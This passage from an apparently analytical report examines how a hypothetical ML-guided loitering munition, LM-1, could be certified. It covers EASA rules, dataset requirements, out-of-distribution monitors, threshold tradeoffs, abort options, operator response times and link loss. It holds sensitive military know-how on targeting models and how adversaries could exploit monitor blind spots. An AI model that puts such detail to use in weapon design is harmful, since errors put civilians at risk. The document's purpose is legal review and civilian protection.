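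EASA's rules are unfinished. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency had yet to respond to them by September. A second proposal is due to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA has addressed "advanced automation", in which a person may be absent during the operation, only in a draft guidance paper from June 2026. An autonomous weapon would belong in that category.

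SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a companion industry standard, ARP6983, which EUROCAE calls ED-324. The committee's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and that publication was due in June 2026. The committee's page on the EUROCAE website, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and supporting material to follow in June 2027.

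The first edition will be deliberately narrow. It covers models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training, which fits LM-1. It also goes no higher than the middle of aviation's five assurance levels, so developers cannot use it for functions whose failure could have the most serious consequences for an aircraft. Information security is out of scope, and that omission matters much more for a weapon than for an airliner.

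### Military certification studies

EASA's rules exclude military aircraft, which each European country certifies for itself. Capdevila Llompart found in *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (2023) that military work on certifying machine learning lagged behind civil work. She later worked with de Cacqueray and Ribas de Amaral, two colleagues at Airbus Defence and Space, on *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, which tries out the draft civil standard on a hypothetical system for recognising military targets from a drone. The system looks for vehicles, infrastructure and weapons in infrared images and passes its findings to a human operator.

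They wrote numerical requirements for most of its datasets, including the one that measures general performance:

- Day, night and the transition between them each make up a third of the images.
- Snow, forest, sea, mountains and cities each make up a fifth.
- Decoys appear in a tenth of the images, and in 40% of a separate set for testing robustness.
- Sixteen per cent of the images contain no target.
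- Labels record the time of day, the environment and the presence of decoys.

The labels are the most valuable part for a reviewer because they let testers report results by condition. The fixed shares don't guarantee that the dataset covers every combination of conditions. A dataset could be one third night and one fifth snow without containing any images of snow at night. Even if testers spread the images evenly over the 15 combinations of time and environment, they would need 44,850 images to have 299 with decoys in each combination. Few real missions would divide their time equally between sea, snow and city, so an overall score from this dataset would describe a mix of conditions that is rare in practice.

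The study works through example requirements but reports no measured results, and it leaves the minimum score as a placeholder. It uses mean average precision, which averages over all classes of target, so a good result for ships could offset a poor one for artillery.

The safety rating is more troubling. Aviation grades a component by how its failure would affect safety, and de Cacqueray and colleagues give target recognition the lowest of the five levels, partly because an operator makes the decisions. They still recommend the full process, for the sake of effectiveness. An army that copied the civil scale unchanged could scrutinise the software that recognises targets less than the software that helps refuel the drone. For a weapon that uses machine learning, the scale would have to count harm to people on the ground from a mistaken strike.

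De Cacqueray and colleagues conclude that the civil process is usable but that secrecy makes it harder to apply. A customer may be unable to tell the manufacturer where and how the system will be used, so the manufacturer may define the wrong ODD and collect the wrong data. They suggest involving the customer in training the model and filling gaps in the data with synthetic images. An Article 36 reviewer with access to both the war plans and the test data might be the first person able to notice a mismatch between them.

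### Conditions for the approval

A reviewer can turn most of these points into binding conditions. For LM-1 they might be:

- **Version:** the approval covers only the trained model, sensors and onboard computer that the testers used.
- **Error limits:** LM-1 must meet a stated limit in each tested combination, and a good average cannot make up for a failure in one of them.
- **Untested combinations:** LM-1 may not operate in them unless an operator confirms every target.
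- **Mix:** the approval states the assumed share of each condition, and the army must report to the reviewer if actual use departs from it by more than a set amount.
- **Boundaries:** testers must try each limit from both sides, and the written limit must include a margin.
- **Independent data:** a body other than the maker holds the final test set, and the reviewer sees every run, including the failures.
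- **Simulation:** simulated results count only where live trials have shown the simulator to be accurate enough.
- **Information for commanders:** the munition comes with a table of error rates by condition, including the number of trials behind each one.

If the maker can't produce enough evidence for the whole ODD, the reviewer can narrow it. Kaakai and colleagues mention a technique from the car industry that divides an ODD into small parts, each tied to its own tests. LM-1's reviewer might begin with the two easiest levels of each factor, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Testing each one to the 1% standard would take 9,568 trials in total, or about 16 months at 20 a day. The army would get a munition for dry or lightly rainy days with the sun well up, little smoke, and nothing more deceptive than a camouflage net. It could apply to add woodland, dusk and decoys later, as it collected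 the evidence.

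## Detecting that the weapon has left its tested conditions

A weapon's operating limits protect people only if someone or something notices when the weapon crosses one. A commander can check many of the conditions before launch, but fog may come in ten minutes later. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, software that checks during use whether the weapon is still inside its operating envelope. The monitor can fail by raising no alarm when the weapon leaves its envelope (a missed exit) or by stopping an engagement when conditions are still inside the envelope (a false abort).

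Some monitors compare named conditions, such as position or visibility, with their written limits. Others use out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a set of statistical methods that flag inputs unlike the training data, even if nobody has named the difference. A weapon that relies on machine learning needs both, because a list of conditions always leaves something out, and a clock is a better check on a time limit than a statistical score.

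### Monitoring named conditions

A parameter monitor reads an instrument and raises an alarm if the value breaches a limit. In LM-1, the example munition, it would check position against the approved box, elapsed time against the 20-minute limit, and time since the operator's last message against the ten-second limit. Engineers can inspect such rules line by line. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that this makes it possible to verify and certify the monitor.

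Visibility is harder to monitor because the measurement is less accurate. LM-1's envelope permits mist as long as visibility is at least 2 kilometres. Suppose its estimates have a standard deviation of 300 metres and the true visibility has fallen to 1.9 kilometres. An alarm set at exactly 2 kilometres would fail to sound 37% of the time. Setting the alarm at 2.5 kilometres would cut this to about 2%, but the alarm would also sound about three quarters of the time when visibility was 2.3 kilometres, which is permitted.

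The monitor has to check combinations of conditions as well as single limits. For example, if the satellite receiver detects signs of jamming, LM-1 may continue only if the enemy is not also using nets or decoys. To check for nets and decoys, the monitor relies on what the commander entered before launch.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which deals with road vehicles, breaks down the claim that a car responds properly to leaving its ODD. The car has to classify each condition correctly, recognise when those conditions put it outside the ODD, and carry out the right manoeuvre. One suggested check is to track how often cars in service fail to detect snowfall. An army could do the same for smoke if it had an independent record of when smoke was present.

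The angle from which a radar views a target is a simple parameter that can help show when a weapon has left its tested conditions. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images taken from different angles above the horizon. Networks trained at a single angle identified 83% to 89% of vehicles at that angle. Across all the networks, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Shaya then trained a network with images of 30 types at the test angle, but with images of the other ten only at an angle 45° away. It correctly identified 9% of the test images of those ten types and labelled nearly 90% as one of the other 30.

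An aircraft's instruments record the radar's angle, so Shaya proposes comparing it with the angle of the nearest training image of each candidate type, and referring the image to an analyst if the gap is large. Shaya didn't test this rule, and an engineer could easily misapply it by checking only the type the network chose. When the network mislabeled a vehicle in the experiment, it mostly chose a type with training images at the right angle, so that check would usually find no gap. The software has to check every type that could plausibly be in the area.

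### How a detector scores an input

OOD detection is meant to catch changes that nobody thought to list. Most methods use values that the recognition model computes at intermediate steps. The model turns an image into a long list of numbers called features. It combines the features into one raw score for each class, such as tank, truck or tractor, and then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 100%.

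The simplest OOD score is the model's confidence, meaning the highest of these probabilities. If the model gives "tank" a probability of 97%, the score is 0.97, and the detector flags images that score below a threshold. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this baseline in 2017, and researchers still compare new methods with it. Its main weakness is that the probabilities must add up to 100% whatever the image shows. A model trained only on tanks, trucks and tractors has to divide that 100% among those three classes even for a picture of an ice-cream van.

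Energy scores avoid this by using the raw scores before the conversion:

energy score = ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃ + …), where z₁, z₂ and so on are the raw scores for the classes.

Suppose that one image has raw scores of 9, 4 and 2, and another has 5, 0 and −2. The differences between the classes are the same, so the model's confidence is 99.2% for both. Their energy scores are about 9.0 and 5.0. If training images usually score around 9, the second image is suspicious even though the model is confident about it. (Some papers put a minus sign in front of the formula, so that unfamiliar images have the higher energy.)

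Distance scores compare the features of a new image with those of known images. Some detectors measure the distance to the average of the nearest class. The Mahalanobis distance also allows for the fact that some features vary more than others. A third version looks for the nearest individual images. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, most of them from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, applied it to radar images of military vehicles in these steps:

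1. Run 10,000 reference images through the model and record their features.
2. Scale each image's list of features to the same length.
3. Measure the distance from each reference image to its nearest neighbour in the set.
4. Sort the distances and set the threshold at the 9,900th, so that 1% of the reference images lie beyond it.
5. Flag any new image whose nearest reference image is farther away than the threshold.

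Density methods estimate how common an input's properties were in the training data. Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) of each training image. They fitted a curve to the distribution of each property, then flagged any new image that fell in the extreme tail of at least one curve. They regard this as true OOD detection because it uses only the image. They class methods that use the model's features or outputs as attempts to detect errors, though most researchers call both kinds OOD detection.

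### Setting a threshold and measuring the result

Engineers can set the threshold using only images from inside the envelope. For example, they can sort 10,000 such images by score and put the threshold at the 500th most unusual, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5% per image. This rate doesn't measure how often the detector misses an exit. To estimate that, testers need images from outside the envelope, and the estimate holds only for exits similar to the ones they tried. Simulation can supply some of these images. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025), for example, provides simulated aerial scenes in different kinds of weather.

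The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one decision. If a monitor checked 20 independent video frames in each flight, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per frame, 64% of flights would have at least one. Successive frames look alike, so the real figure would be lower, and engineers can lower it further by requiring several flagged frames in a row. But that takes time, and a munition diving at 50 metres per second covers 100 metres in two seconds. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that evaluations that consider only accuracy leave out time.

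Researchers mostly compare detectors by two figures. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), covers every possible threshold. *SG-OIF* (2025) describes it as the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal input gets a more abnormal score than a randomly chosen normal one. A detector that guesses at random scores 50% and a perfect one scores 100%. A detector that scores below 50% tends to rate normal inputs as more abnormal than abnormal ones.

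The other figure is FPR95, the false-positive rate at 95% detection, which papers define in opposite ways. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) uses the more common definition, in which the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that it also accepts. For a weapon, that is the rate of missed exits when the monitor wrongly flags 5% of encounters inside the envelope. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the reverse, in which the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged. A reviewer who finds an FPR95 of 20% in a maker's report needs to ask whether it measures missed exits or false aborts.

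Benchmark figures can also be too optimistic because researchers often use the test data to choose the threshold. A weapon has to work with a threshold fixed beforehand on other data. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a paper on identifying radio transmitters, separately reports the error rate at such a threshold.

### Results on photographs, radar and infrared images

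Detectors do well when the unfamiliar images look very different from the familiar ones and badly when they look similar. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on a strong model trained to recognise 1,000 classes of object in ordinary photographs. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, the best detector for each test set missed 1.2% of a set of plant photographs, 16.9% of an established and more carefully checked set, and 65.0% of the researchers' own new set.

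That set consists of 655 photographs that earlier labellers had wrongly placed in one of the 1,000 classes, such as a tropical fish labelled as an electric ray. These cases are more relevant to a weapon, since an unusual tractor or a good decoy also resembles something in the training data. Even these results overstate how well a weapon's detector would perform, because they come from the best detector for each test set, while a weapon would have to carry one chosen in advance.

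AUROC did not reflect much of the difference between test sets. It was 83.3% on the next hardest set and 84.2% on the new one, although the share of missed images rose from 48.2% to 65.0%. A maker who reported only AUROC could therefore omit the increase in missed exits.

Rozumnyi and colleagues got much better results when they could name the unfamiliar objects in advance. They used models that match pictures to words, and flagged an image as unfamiliar if it fitted a list of outside labels better than the familiar ones. The best combination missed about 51% of the new set when a language model wrote the list, compared with 6% when the list contained the correct names. Engineers could give a weapon a similar list of known decoys, but the list would not help much with decoys they had never heard of.

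Newer scores are improving on the baseline. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average FPR95 of 39% on one network over five test sets, compared with 58% for confidence. But a method that works with one network may fail with another. In *Open Horizons* (2025), a nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 88% on a network trained with images and captions, but only 53% on an older network, which is little better than guessing.

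Radar results are just as uneven. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) measured how well several scores detected one type of ship left out of training. For tankers in fairly sharp images from the Gaofen-3 satellite, the best distance score had an AUROC of 88%, while confidence had 43%, worse than guessing. For tankers in coarser images from Sentinel-1, distance fell to 49% and confidence rose to 58%. Across three types of ship and both satellites, the best AUROC ranged from 58% to 88%, even though the researchers could pick the best of six pretrained models for each score.

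Research on photographs may not carry over to a weapon's sensors for other reasons too. *RS-OOD* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing methods are poorly suited to images taken from above, because data are scarce and the scenes contain objects at many different scales. *WiSE-OD* (2025) notes that the usual way of training infrared models gives good results on familiar images but often makes the models less robust on unfamiliar ones. LM-1's makers would therefore have to measure missed exits using the weapon's own thermal camera.

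*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) identifies another gap in the benchmarks. If an object detector fails to detect an unfamiliar object, there is nothing to score. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) describes the standard benchmark as evaluating only detections above a confidence threshold, so AUROC and FPR95 don't count objects that the model fails to detect. If LM-1's model failed to detect an unfamiliar ambulance beside a tank, the munition would not select the ambulance but could still destroy it in the explosion.

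### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss some of the model's mistakes. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated such a detector by using the test images' known labels to flag every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. In most of the experiments with new kinds of object, this ideal detector missed more than 7% of the errors, because the model had made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the researchers altered the images, for instance by blurring them.

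A detector can also reject correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in three steps, a model's accuracy on them fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. There is no obvious step at which the photographs become "out of distribution". A detector that flagged every photograph at the first step would have rejected about four correct answers for every wrong one.

Rainey and colleagues found both problems in radar images of military vehicles. They trained their models on simulated images with heavy artificial noise, then tested them on clean simulated images and on real ones. For one model, the detector flagged 66% of the clean simulated images, yet the model classified 98% of those correctly. The detector flagged 30% of the real images but caught only about 194 of the model's 417 errors on them. When they tested four models on real images taken from a steeper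 angle, the model with the most flagged images was also the most accurate. They concluded that OOD detection cannot serve as a proxy for a model's performance.

An alarm matters legally even when the model would have been right, because it indicates that the tests may not cover the current conditions. But a weapon also needs protection against mistakes on familiar inputs. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's guidance calls for monitoring the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation. The paper proposes discarding an answer if the internal features that should support it are absent.

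Such a check might help with a fault Shaya found in radar models. When the vehicle was blanked out of every training and test image, a network still identified the correct one of 40 vehicle types 63% of the time, using only the background. A model that relies on the background could give confident, correct answers throughout its tests, then fail when the same vehicles appeared in a different landscape.

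Dario and colleagues combined three monitors in a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude, one checked the four image properties, and one looked for unusual features inside the model. The model made errors on 20.2% of the test images. Each monitor caught about a fifth of these errors, and together they caught 48%, so they mostly caught different errors. But they also rejected 39% of the images the model had got right, or 31% of all images, which Dario and colleagues consider too many for safety-critical use.

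With moderate artificial blur, the monitor of image properties rejected every image, including the 58% that the model had handled correctly. With light artificial fog, it caught only 37% of the model's errors. Light fog is probably more dangerous for a weapon, because it causes errors without making every image look abnormal.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that in some settings no method can reliably learn to detect inputs from classes that were absent from its training data. It also finds conditions under which learning is possible, some of them realistic. If a decoy produces exactly the same image as a tank, for instance, no score calculated from that image can separate the two, although another sensor might. A maker who says that a monitor will catch "anything unusual" should therefore have to explain what kinds of unusual input the claim assumes.

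### How the number of exits changes the result

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of envelope exits and wrongly flags 5% of encounters inside the envelope. In 10,000 encounters, of which 2% lie outside:

- 200 encounters are outside the envelope. The monitor catches 180 and misses 20.
- 9,800 encounters are inside. The monitor wrongly flags 490 of them.

Of the 670 alarms, 73% are false, so operators may well come to distrust the monitor. It is still useful, because only 20 of the 9,330 encounters it clears (about one in 470) are outside the envelope.

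If the enemy changes its behaviour and 30% of encounters fall outside the envelope, the same monitor catches 2,700 of the 3,000 exits and misses 300. False aborts fall to 350, only 11% of all aborts, so operators might conclude that the monitor was working better. But about one in 23 of the encounters it clears is now outside the envelope.

This example assumes that the monitor still catches 90% of exits, which may be too high. The 90% could be an average over equal numbers of two kinds of exit, with the monitor catching 99% of those caused by snow and 81% of those caused by a new type of camouflage. If the extra exits all came from the camouflage, there would be 100 encounters with snow and 2,900 with camouflage, and the monitor would miss about 552 of them. An enemy trying to deceive the weapon will tend to add exits of the kind the monitor misses.

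The monitor in the example is also better than many real ones. On the hardest test set used by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the best detector missed 65% of unfamiliar images while wrongly flagging 5% of familiar ones. At that miss rate, the monitor would miss 130 of the 200 exits, or 1,950 of the 3,000.

### Choosing the threshold

A stricter threshold reduces missed exits but increases false aborts. The table shows this tradeoff for the example monitor, assuming that the scores for encounters inside and outside the tested conditions follow two bell curves of equal width. Its AUROC would then be about 98%.

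| Inside encounters wrongly flagged | Exits caught | Missed exits, 2% outside | False aborts, 2% outside | Missed exits, 30% outside | False aborts, 30% outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 55 | 98 | 823 | 70 |
| 5% | 90% | 20 | 490 | 300 | 350 |
| 10% | 95% | 10 | 980 | 150 | 700 |
| 20% | 98% | 4 | 1,960 | 56 | 1,400 |

When 2% of encounters are outside the tested conditions, moving from the second row to the third prevents ten missed exits but causes 490 more false aborts, or 49 for each missed exit prevented. When 30% are outside, the same change causes only 2.3 false aborts for each missed exit prevented. An army might reasonably reject the stricter setting in the first case but would find it hard to justify rejecting it in the second.

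The choice is harder with a weaker monitor. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) describes a system that detects damaged rotor blades on drones. In one test, catching 80% of the damage meant false alarms in 20.4% of healthy cases. Catching 90% raised this to 46.0%, and catching 95% raised it to 69.4%. The paper recommends the 80% setting because missed faults are more serious than false alarms. Someone who considered missed faults even more serious could use the same data to argue for 90%.

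Setting a weapon's detection threshold means weighing the risk of striking the wrong people against the military disadvantage of letting targets go. The maker is poorly suited to this decision because it has a commercial reason to prefer a lenient threshold. Customers see false aborts in every exercise, while missed exits from the tested conditions may not come to light until a war. Operators who have just had many false alarms also have reason to prefer a lenient one. The officials who approve the weapon should therefore decide how lenient the threshold may be, after engineers have shown them the error rates and commanders have explained how an aborted attack would affect a mission. Commanders could then choose a stricter setting for a particular mission, but not a more lenient one.

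The choice of threshold affects duties under both Article 36 and Article 57, though neither mentions thresholds. Once an autonomous weapon is active and no operator is watching, only its own sensors and software can detect a reason to cancel the attack under Article 57. Loosening the threshold makes the weapon less likely to break off or refer the decision to an operator in time. If a stricter setting was available and had few drawbacks, an investigator could reasonably ask whether the army took all feasible precautions. The army might reply that repeated aborts would have left soldiers exposed or led it to use a less accurate weapon, which could also be a legitimate consideration.

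For the legal review, the threshold is part of the weapon. Two munitions with the same model but different thresholds will strike different things, so test results for one can't be used to certify the other. Someone also has to turn the American directive's "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements into a number, and if the officials don't choose it, an engineer will by default.

The approval should state the threshold, both error rates, the data behind them and the assumed share of encounters outside the tested conditions. It can also state when that assumption no longer holds. Suppose reviewers decide that at most one in 100 cleared encounters may be outside those conditions. At the 5% setting, the monitor meets this requirement only while fewer than about 9% of all encounters are outside. An army cannot count exits directly during a war, but it can count alarms. At a 9% share, roughly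 one encounter in eight would set off an alarm, compared with one in 15 at the original 2%. A commander who saw such a rise would have reason to switch to a stricter setting or stop using the weapon. A low alarm rate would be less informative, because exits that the monitor rarely catches would hardly raise it.

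## Aborting or asking a human after the limits are crossed

An alarm from the monitor is useful only if the weapon then does something safer than continuing. Under the American directive on autonomous weapons, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

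The U.S. Department of Defense applies this clause to all of its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so the defensive guns that skip the senior review must comply too. Because the weapon needs the input before it continues, an operator's silence does not count as permission. The clause sets no limit on how long a weapon may wait for an answer and doesn't define "terminate" for a munition already in the air. The Pentagon may change the wording in the revision ordered in June 2026. It must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

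### The duty to cancel an attack

Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, people must call off an attack once they learn that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that civilians would suffer excessive harm. The duty can continue after launch. At a press briefing on 18 April 1999, NATO described a pilot who had already released a guided weapon at a Yugoslav radar when he noticed a church nearby. He steered the weapon into some woods.

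An autonomous weapon may have no pilot to notice a church and abort the attack. The ICRC concludes that designers must let the user monitor the situation and deactivate the weapon in time. If the user cannot do this, the weapon needs an effective means of destroying or neutralising itself, plus a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC adds that these features alone do not satisfy the legal duty. If a slower weapon that a person could stop would do the job, the law may require using it instead of one that strikes too fast for anyone to intervene.

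The directive's clause and Article 57(2)(b) overlap but apply to different events. If LM-1, the example munition, has a tank in view when its 20 minutes run out, the clause requires it to stop even though the tank is still a lawful target. Conversely, a weapon may be inside its box, on time and in good weather when headquarters learns that families are sheltering in the building next to its target. The weapon has crossed no limit it can detect, but the attack may have become unlawful. It therefore needs a way to receive an order to stop as well as a way to detect when it has left its envelope.

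### What a weapon can do instead of striking

Each alternative to a strike can cause harm of its own, and each becomes impossible at some point.

| Response | Harm it can cause | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | The target stays free to attack | After the weapon has fired or begun its final dive |
| Break off | An armed munition keeps flying, perhaps over civilians | When it can no longer turn far enough to miss |
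| Return | It may lead the enemy to the launch crew, or explode on landing | When it lacks the fuel or cannot trust its navigation |
| Disarm | The falling body can kill, and the explosive remains on the ground | When the fuze has fired, or earlier if the fuze cannot be made safe again |
| Self-destruct over a chosen area | Fragments hit anyone who has moved into the area | When it can no longer reach the area |
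| Refer to a human | The delay lets the target escape, and the radio signal may reveal the operator's position | When an answer cannot arrive in time to act on it |

The deadline for breaking off depends on how sharply the munition can turn. Suppose LM-1 has to move its point of impact 80 metres to spare people beside the target, and can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared. Then

time needed = √(2 × distance ÷ acceleration) = √(2 × 80 ÷ 10) = 4 seconds.

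At 50 metres per second, LM-1 therefore has to start turning at least 200 metres before impact. Disarming it later would prevent the explosion but not the collision. A 15-kilogram munition at that speed has about as much kinetic energy as a one-tonne car at 22 kilometres per hour.

Before launch, the commander has to choose an area where LM-1 can self-destruct and make sure that the area stays empty. If jamming can put LM-1 300 metres from its calculated position, and its fragments are dangerous within 20 metres, the area needs a radius of at least 320 metres. A field well inside LM-1's search box is the natural choice, since the commander must already keep the box clear of civilians.

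### Weapons without a minimal risk condition

A loitering munition that has not begun its dive can come closest to a car's safe stop by flying to an empty field and destroying itself, but a defensive weapon may have no equivalent.

When a close-in gun that shoots down missiles leaves its tested conditions, no single preset response is safe in every case, whether the gun protects a ship or a base. For example, a ship's gun might detect an object 6 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second, before heavy interference takes the gun outside those conditions. The object would arrive 20 seconds after detection. Sailors may die if the gun stops firing and the object is a missile, but if it keeps firing and the object is a friendly aircraft, the aircraft's crew may die. American Patriot crews faced a similar choice in 2003.

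A partial solution is for the gun to switch to a narrower rule, such as firing only at objects that are below 100 metres, faster than 200 metres per second and heading for the ship. That would spare an airliner but might not spare a friendly jet coming in low. Engineers would also have to test the narrower rule in heavy interference, because the interference affects the radar that measures height and speed.

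Supervision also helps, within limits. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Whether an operator can do that within 20 seconds depends on how much of that time is left when they learn of the problem.

### The time available for asking an operator

Suppose LM-1 is diving at a vehicle and its monitor raises an alarm 600 metres from impact. At 50 metres per second, 12 seconds remain. If the radio link takes a second in each direction, then

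time for the operator = 12 − 1 (sending the image) − 1 (sending the answer) − 4 (turning away) = 6 seconds.

In those 6 seconds the operator has to notice the request, work out what the image shows, decide and press a button. UN Regulation 157 normally gives a driver at least 10 seconds just to take over a car.

Research on driving gives some idea of how long people need to take over. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that takeover took about 2.7 seconds on average. That would fit within the time LM-1 allows, but a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is happening on the road. *"Take Over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers given five seconds' warning reacted sooner than those given seven, but generally made worse decisions.

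Takeover times also vary a great deal between people. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when asked to do so in non-emergency conditions. An army that designed its system around the average operator would leave slower operators without enough time.

In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), the closest study to LM-1's problem, Lu, Coster and de Winter measured understanding directly. They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting one to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct what they had seen. The participants' accuracy about the number and positions of the cars stopped improving once the scenes lasted about 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. An operator judging whether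 a truck is driving towards the target needs both kinds of information.

If the operator needs 12 seconds, the whole process takes 18, and the request has to go out at least 900 metres before impact. If the operator needs 20 seconds, the distance rises to 1,300 metres. Both operator times are estimates from people watching familiar road scenes. A trained operator might be quicker, but one supervising several munitions or looking at a grainy thermal image might well be slower.

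It is therefore better for LM-1 to ask the operator before it dives. While it is circling, a 30-second wait takes up only a fortieth of its 20 minutes, and the operator can request another view. The approval could require LM-1 to refer any doubtful target to the operator at this stage and to break off automatically if an alarm sounds during the dive. The operator would still need a cancel button, because a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 170 metres in a 12-second dive.

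LM-1's specimen envelope permits gaps of up to ten seconds in the operator's link, which is tolerable during a search but too long during the dive. If a ten-second gap began at 600 metres, the link would return only two seconds before impact, and LM-1 needs four seconds to turn away. The drafter should set a much shorter limit for the dive.

### Operators who approve by default

Even with enough time, an operator may simply accept the machine's recommendation, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed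 it about 65% of the time, even though fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

Students in a laboratory had less training and less at stake than soldiers do, but they could check the aid against separate instruments, which LM-1's operator may not have. The operator sees images from the same cameras that led to the model's error, probably with the word "tank" and a confidence score beside them.

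There is some evidence that people approve an AI system's targets by default in war. Abraham reported in *"Lavender"* (2024), published by +972 Magazine, that Israeli intelligence officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system had marked as a target in Gaza, mostly to confirm that the person was male. One called himself a "stamp of approval". The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The disputed system recommended targets to people and was not an autonomous weapon, but a munition's request for approval would depend on the same kind of human check.

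The design of the request can reduce the problem. If LM-1 strikes unless the operator objects, a distracted operator in effect approves the strike, whereas if it aborts unless the operator agrees, the army misses a target. The directive's clause requires the second arrangement once a weapon has left its constraints. Some forces already use it more widely. Tan cites a 2023 interview in which the chief executive of Anduril, an American defence company, said that the operator of its Altius drone makes the final decision to engage or abort, although the drone could carry out the whole mission itself.

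The operator's screen should also show why LM-1 needs a human decision. A message such as "Smoke hides 45% of the vehicle; the approved limit is 40%" gives the operator something to check, whereas "Confirm target?" encourages approval without checking. During exercises, armies could test operators by including requests that they ought to refuse and recording how many they approve. The Arms Control Association reported that the defence bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 2026 would require records of target-selection data and logic. Those records would be more useful if they also included how long each operator looked at each request and how often each operator refused.

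### When the link is lost

If jamming cuts the link, LM-1 cannot contact an operator and does whatever engineers and commanders chose before launch. Always aborting gives the enemy an easy defence, since a jammer can stop a whole salvo, but always continuing lets the enemy remove the operator from the decision, perhaps in the same conditions that triggered the request.

The committee's bill would also require fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. Manual control makes sense if the targeting software fails, but it cannot help if the link a person would use to take control fails.

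If the approval lists a working communications link as a constraint, as LM-1's does, losing the link is itself an envelope exit. The directive's clause then requires the munition to terminate the engagement, because it cannot obtain human input. If the approval does not list the link, the weapon may continue while the other limits hold. Leaving out the communications limit therefore allows the weapon to strike when no one can stop it.

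One compromise is to let the weapon continue only against a target a person has already chosen. Tan reports that earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 munition could pursue a selected target after losing their data link. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators chose the final groups of targets at Russian airfields, and the drones could adjust their flight and strike even if they lost the signal. By contrast, Russia's V2U munition can reportedly select its own targets without a radio link.

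The compromise works less well when the target changes. Tan describes a swarm of drones sent against a formation of tanks that aircraft had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the original permission includes searching for each one. If the link is down, the safer preset is to treat the permission as expired once the drones can no longer match a vehicle to one the operator saw.

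For LM-1, the preset response could depend on the stage of the attack:

- **Searching:** climb and try to regain the link for up to a minute, then fly to the disposal area and self-destruct.
- **Diving, with more than four seconds left:** break off, then do the same.
- **Diving, with four seconds or less left:** disarm if the fuze allows it, and otherwise continue.

The last line is uncomfortable, but a late turn could send an armed munition into people beside the target. The commander needs to know before launch that nobody can reliably prevent a strike in the final 200 metres.

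### Run-time assurance

The software that carries out these responses should not depend on the learned model that may have caused the problem. Run-time assurance separates the two. A complex controller does the normal work, a monitor checks whether the system is approaching a dangerous state, and a simple, verified controller takes over if it is. Sha set out the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Engineers have to prove that the switch happens early enough for the simple controller to succeed, but not that the complex one is always right.

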